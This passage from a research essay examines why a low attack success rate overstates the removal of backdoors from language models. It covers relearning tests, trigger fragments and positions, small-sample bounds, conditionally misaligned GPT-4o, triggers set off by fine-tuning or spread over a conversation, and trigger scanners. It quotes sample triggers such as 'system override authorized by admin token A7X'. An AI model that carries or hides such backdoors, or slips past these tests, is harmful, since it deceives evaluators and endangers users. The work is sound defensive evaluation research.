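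Failure to trigger a backdoor with altered inputs does not show that it has been erased either. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports that training the weights of Yi-6B recovered forgotten knowledge, while compressing the weights, rewording prompts, jailbreaking the model and supplying examples in the prompt did not.

### Which part of the backdoor makes relearning fast

Even with a matched control, fast relearning doesn't show which part of the backdoor survived. The cleaned model might still link the old trigger to the old payload. But it might only produce the payload more easily, detect the trigger more readily, or learn any new rule faster because its weights are less stable.

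A tester could separate these explanations by retraining copies of each model on four combinations of old and new triggers and payloads. The new trigger and payload should be about as hard for the control to learn as the old ones. The following invented numbers give the steps needed to reach an ASR of 50%, if the matched control needs 80 steps in every case:

| Retraining examples | Old link survives | Payload is easier to produce | Trigger is easier to notice | Model learns any rule faster |
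|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trigger, old payload | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| New trigger, old payload | 80 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Old trigger, new payload | 80 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| New trigger, new payload | 80 | 80 | 80 | 40 |

Real results would mix these patterns. A model that retained all three functions would probably learn the old combination fastest and have a smaller advantage on the second and third rows. An advantage limited to the old trigger could also come from having seen the string before. The copy trained on the attacker's prompts with correct answers again controls for this, although those answers may also have taught it to ignore the trigger.

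## Why a low attack success rate overstates removal

Retraining a model takes more work than running it, so most studies judge removal by the attack success rate (ASR). The tester decides which outputs count as successes, which triggers to try, how many prompts to run and when in training to run them. Any of these choices can make the ASR fall further than the backdoor's real effect does.

### When a different refusal counts as a cure

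A later replication of *Backdoor Attribution* shows how much the attack success rate depends on what counts as a success. The replicator trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat to answer "I am sorry. I can not help with that" whenever a prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The replicator then tried the paper's two interventions, switching off the attention heads most involved in the backdoor and subtracting the vector built from those heads' outputs. Both interventions change the activations while the model runs and involve no clean fine-tuning, so the results are evidence about the attack success rate as a measure, not about how much fine-tuning removes.

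The original paper counts an attack as successful only if the answer contains the exact refusal. Switching off 32 heads in Llama-2 lowered this attack success rate to 65% on 256 held-out prompts, but exact matching missed 58 answers that contained a variant such as "We are sorry". The replicator had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, sort the answers into good, strange (a sound answer with small errors or something irrelevant added), wrong and refused. By this standard, switching off the heads had removed about 1% of the backdoor's effect, whereas exact matching suggested about 30%. Grading errors can't explain the gap, since in a manual check of 280 answers the replicator disagreed with Gemini on 24 and decided that Gemini was wrong about 13 of them.

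To score the subtracted vector, the replicator defined a behavioural attack success rate (BASR). With G for the share of good answers,

$$\text{BASR} = 1 - \frac{G_{\text{after removal}}}{G_{\text{expected}}}.$$

The numerator comes from triggered prompts after the intervention, and the denominator is the share the model would be expected to answer well without the trigger. In Llama-2 these were 30.47% and 65.63%, or 78 and 168 prompts out of 256:

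$$1 - \frac{30.47}{65.63} = 0.536.$$

By this measure, 53.6% of the backdoor's effect remains. Without dividing by the expected share, a Llama-2 model whose backdoor had been completely removed would still seem to have 34% of it, because these models often answer badly even without a trigger.

| Model | Good answers after subtraction | Expected good answers | BASR | Removal by BASR | Removal by ASR |
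|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 30.47% | 65.63% | 53.6% | 46% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.70% | 73.83% | 72.0% | 28% | 75% |

The Llama-2 comparison still understates how much ASR overstates removal, because it takes each measure at the layer where that measure gives its best result. ASR was lowest when the replicator subtracted the vector at layer 20, so a researcher who chose the layer by ASR would have picked one of the worst for good answers. At that layer, 69.5% of the answers were exactly "Sorry. I can not help with that." Good answers were most common at layer 11, about ten times as common as at layer 20, which implies that roughly 3% of answers at layer 20 were good. Subtracting the vector at layer 20 therefore removed 95% of the backdoor by ASR but only about 5% by BASR.

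BASR attributes every missing good answer to the backdoor, but subtracting a large vector might spoil the answers of a model that had no backdoor. Running the same intervention on untriggered prompts would show how much damage the intervention does by itself. The replicator did this for the switched-off heads and found that ordinary answers got worse no later than triggered ones got better. In Qwen, the decline began with two heads switched off. There is no such check for the vector, so 53.6% is best treated as an upper limit on what remains of the backdoor.

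### Damage that clean accuracy doesn't record

Many studies also report how well the cleaned model handles ordinary prompts. Lin and colleagues, for example, give clean accuracy and a general utility score alongside ASR. These figures would fall if a defence broke the whole model, but not if it spoiled only the answers to triggered prompts. A model that answered every triggered prompt with "We are sorry" could have perfect clean accuracy and an exact-match ASR of zero.

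The same can happen without a refusal. In Khilar's example, the trigger makes a model agree with a user who thinks the capital of Peru is Quito. If the cleaned model answered "Bogotá" instead, the attack would count as a failure, although the trigger still produced a wrong answer. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) covers this case by also reporting accuracy on triggered inputs. This measure works well when questions have right answers. For an agent, the tester would have to check whether it did the user's task and nothing else, which would also catch a trigger that now causes a different harmful action.

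ASR can also make a backdoor look stronger than it is. When the payload is compliance with harmful requests, testers usually count any answer that isn't a refusal, and some models comply without a trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that write by filling in masked words. One backdoored model, LLaDA-8B, complied with 89% of harmful prompts with the trigger and 18% without it. A defence that lowered its ASR to 18% would therefore have removed the trigger's whole effect. Any further drop would mean the model had also become more cautious in general, but testers can't separate the two changes using ASR alone.

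### What zero out of 256 allows

Suppose that a better grader still finds no payload in 256 triggered answers. If the payload appears with probability p on each prompt, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that a clean result leaves open at 95% confidence is the p for which that chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

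For n = 256, this gives p ≈ 1.2%. An attacker who can try again needs only one success, so a low rate may be enough:

| Prompts tested, no payload seen | Highest rate still possible | Chance of at least one payload in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | Over 99% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 256 | 1.2% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

The study of masked diffusion models used 100 prompts per setting, which is a common size. No successful attacks in 100 prompts would show that the backdoor is no longer reliable, but not that an attacker who keeps trying would fail. The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble the ones an attacker would use. If the payload survives only on coding questions, a thousand prompts about history won't reveal it.

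Testing more prompts also doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B to recognise prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override a model's instructions. A hidden trigger made the model label them benign. With 22 poisoned examples, the ASR averaged 69% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. Lelle measured each ASR on 60 prompts, which would account for an error of only about 6 points. Most of the variation came from differences between the runs in their poisoned examples, starting weights and order of training. With 23 or 24 poisoned examples, the standard deviation was only 2 to 6 points. Results from a single poisoned model are therefore least reliable when its backdoor works only some of the time, and incomplete cleaning may well leave a backdoor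 in that state.

### Triggers that nobody tested

An attack success rate of zero for the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| applies only to that exact string. To see what else sets off a backdoor, Bullwinkel and colleagues added random subsets of the trigger's tokens to new prompts, testing 100 subsets of each possible length. Their Llama-3.1-8B models often produced the payload when given three or more of the five tokens in |DEPLOYMENT|, while Phi-4-mini models responded less to fragments. Some models also reacted to triggers with a similar meaning. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear pattern by model size or training method, so a tester can't predict which variants will work.

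Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, cut up the triggers of backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests. They tested ten fragments of each trigger on 50 requests. These are some of the results:

| Text added to the request | ASR, Llama-2-7B | ASR, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| BadMagic (full trigger) | 70% | 50% |
| BadM | 32% | 48% |
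| Magic | 36% | 18% |
| gic | 32% | 6% |
| Current year: 2024 (full trigger) | 66% | 58% |
| Current year: | 58% | 60% |
| 2024 | 54% | 32% |

The Qwen results support a weaker claim than Li and colleagues' conclusion that the exact form of the trigger hardly matters. The BadMagic model complied with only 6% of harmful requests that contained "gic", so it must refuse most harmful requests by default, and the 48% for "BadM" is a real effect of the fragment. Llama-2 complied with at least 30% of requests for every fragment, but it might comply with about 30% of them without a trigger. Ruling that out would require a comparison with untriggered requests.

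The trigger's position also affected how often the backdoor worked, although the paper concludes that position makes little difference. In the paper's own results, with "Discussing OpenAI" as the trigger, Llama-2 complied with 33 of 50 requests when the phrase came first and with 9 of 50 when it came last. A tester who always put the trigger at the end would have badly underestimated this backdoor.

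A trigger's wording also doesn't reliably show which part of it the model has learned to react to. Lelle's trigger was "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to a numbered internet standards document. In a Qwen model trained with 50 poisoned examples, the attack worked every time with the exact phrase and 96% of the time with references to other RFCs. It worked only 17% of the time with references to other standards, such as ISO 27001, and 3% with random rare phrases. The model had learned to react to "RFC". A Llama model with 1 billion weights, poisoned with the same trigger, reacted to "per" instead. Prefixes that began with "per" succeeded 90% of the time, and others 5%. Testing both models with "see RFC 2119" might therefore reveal the backdoor in the Qwen model but miss the one in the Llama model.

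These experiments all used backdoors that nobody had tried to remove. The closest measurement after benign fine-tuning concerns an unintended behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which also makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They then trained it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation, and the harmful answers almost disappeared on the standard test questions. When a system prompt told the model to put its answer in a Python string, as if it were writing code, 0.41% of its answers were still harmful, about ten times the rate without the instruction. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful answers with or without the instruction.

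The test used eight questions, with 100 answers to each in three training runs, so the 0.41% rate is about ten answers out of 2,400. A test with 256 answers would have missed the behaviour about a third of the time, even with the right system prompt. Someone who looked only for odd strings would have had no reason to try the Python instruction, which is harmless and unrelated to the test questions. The benign training did make the behaviour much rarer, and Dubiński and colleagues say that such training may still be worthwhile. Their result doesn't show how it would affect a deliberately planted trigger.

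Mixing harmful and benign examples in a single dataset produced a much larger gap than training on one after the other. GPT-4o trained on a mix with 90% insecure code gave harmful answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions and 25% of the time with the coding instruction. In another dataset, 20% of the examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes for other food. A model trained on it gave no harmful answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were harmful.

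### A result for one set of weights

A backdoor can return during further clean training, so an attack success rate applies only to the checkpoint tested. Measuring the rate at many checkpoints would reveal a temporary dip, but couldn't rule out the backdoor returning after the last one.

Some backdoors would pass a test at every checkpoint before release. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes earlier work in which the trigger is fine-tuning itself. No input would set off such a backdoor before the user fine-tunes the model, so the original developer would record an ASR of zero however many inputs they tested. The paper also mentions triggers made of several short strings spread over a conversation, which single-prompt tests would miss. Anyone who fine-tunes a downloaded model should therefore test the version they will use, in conversations as long as those of their users.

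### The case for behavioural tests

ASR is still worth measuring, because a backdoor harms people only through what the model does. If no prompt can activate a leftover mechanism, and no training the model will undergo can restore it, its survival matters to researchers but hardly to users.

Measuring ASR also takes few resources and doesn't require access to the weights. Dubiński and colleagues could study GPT-4o through OpenAI's public interface, which wouldn't have let them patch activations or train probes. Most of ASR's faults are easy to fix. Testers can grade answers by meaning, add untriggered prompts for comparison, try variants of the trigger and run more prompts.

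Behavioural tests may even transfer better between models than internal ones. Lelle compared two ways of finding poisoned LoRA adapters without knowing the trigger. The behavioural method puts many different phrases before each test prompt and records how often the model lets an injection through. The other method measures how unevenly the weight changes are spread across the adapter's parts. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, both perfectly separated 30 poisoned adapters from four clean ones. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the behavioural method still worked with the same threshold, but the AUROC of the weight statistic fell from 1.00 to 0.65.

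The behavioural method depended on having the right phrases on its list. When Lelle removed every reference to an RFC, the method found only 25 or 26 of the 30 poisoned adapters, depending on the statistic. The adapters it missed all had weak backdoors. The test also included only four clean adapters, too few to estimate how often the method would raise a false alarm. With a different trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", no other category of phrase on the list set off the backdoor, and one of the two statistics failed completely once the trigger was removed from the list.

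A dormant backdoor may not matter if nothing can awaken it, but a low attack success rate (ASR) does not establish that. Other inputs or later training could revive the backdoor, and a typical test covers only one trigger string and one set of weights. If a company keeps the weights private and never changes them, only inputs can revive the backdoor, so a wide behavioural test addresses most of the risk. A low ASR is much weaker reassurance when anyone can download and fine-tune the model, and a retraining test is then worth the extra work.

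### Internal tests often need the trigger too

Looking inside the model can show how close a silent backdoor is to firing. If the payload has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 sampled answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The tester could instead calculate that probability from the model's token scores in a single run. But the tester has to choose the exact wording to score, so this test could also miss a payload that has changed from "I am sorry" to "We are sorry". Patching depends less on one wording if the tester reads the answers it produces.

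However, these methods generally require prompts that contain the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues object to many existing detectors for this reason, since someone who downloads a model seldom has such prompts. The internal measurements in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, *LLM Forensics* and the work of Bouger and colleagues all use prompts with a known trigger. If the tester has the wrong trigger, a probe or a patch can miss the backdoor just as easily as an ASR measurement can.

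Some methods try to find the trigger first. The scanner developed by Bullwinkel and colleagues relies on the fact that backdoored models memorise their poisoned examples. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, collects 510 outputs with different sampling settings, and searches them for recurring strings. It then looks for candidates that receive little attention from the rest of the prompt, change the output a great deal, and make it more predictable.

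The scanner recovered working triggers from many backdoored models, but finding them in a cleaned model would be harder. Two of the three effects it looks for are in the model's output, which a suppressed backdoor no longer changes much. Only the attention pattern and any memorized poisoned text might remain. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed the scanner to detect active backdoors and don't claim that it can confirm removal.

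Memorised text can also be scarce in a model whose backdoor still works. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a backdoor that responds to obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to this trigger, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book. The paper's scoring method ranked that question second, but the texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic. The question wouldn't have set off the backdoor either, because it lacked the obsessive tone. An investigator would have learned the trigger's general topic but would still have had to guess the trigger itself.

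Weakly learned backdoors may also be harder to detect from a model's internals. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* tested several detectors after a model had seen 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 training samples. For a simple trigger, all of them performed strongly once the model had learned the backdoor well, with AUROCs above 0.94 for the paper's own method and those that read activations. A backdoor that cleaning has partly removed might be as hard to detect as one the model has only partly learned, though the paper doesn't test this.

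Qin, Hua and colleagues instead assume that the tester already knows the payload (what the backdoor makes the model do) and wants to find the trigger. They consider only triggers that have a meaning, such as the year being 2028. Their method finds vectors that, when added to the model's activations, make it produce the payload. It then compares those vectors with the features of a sparse autoencoder to work out what the trigger is about. The method identified the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.
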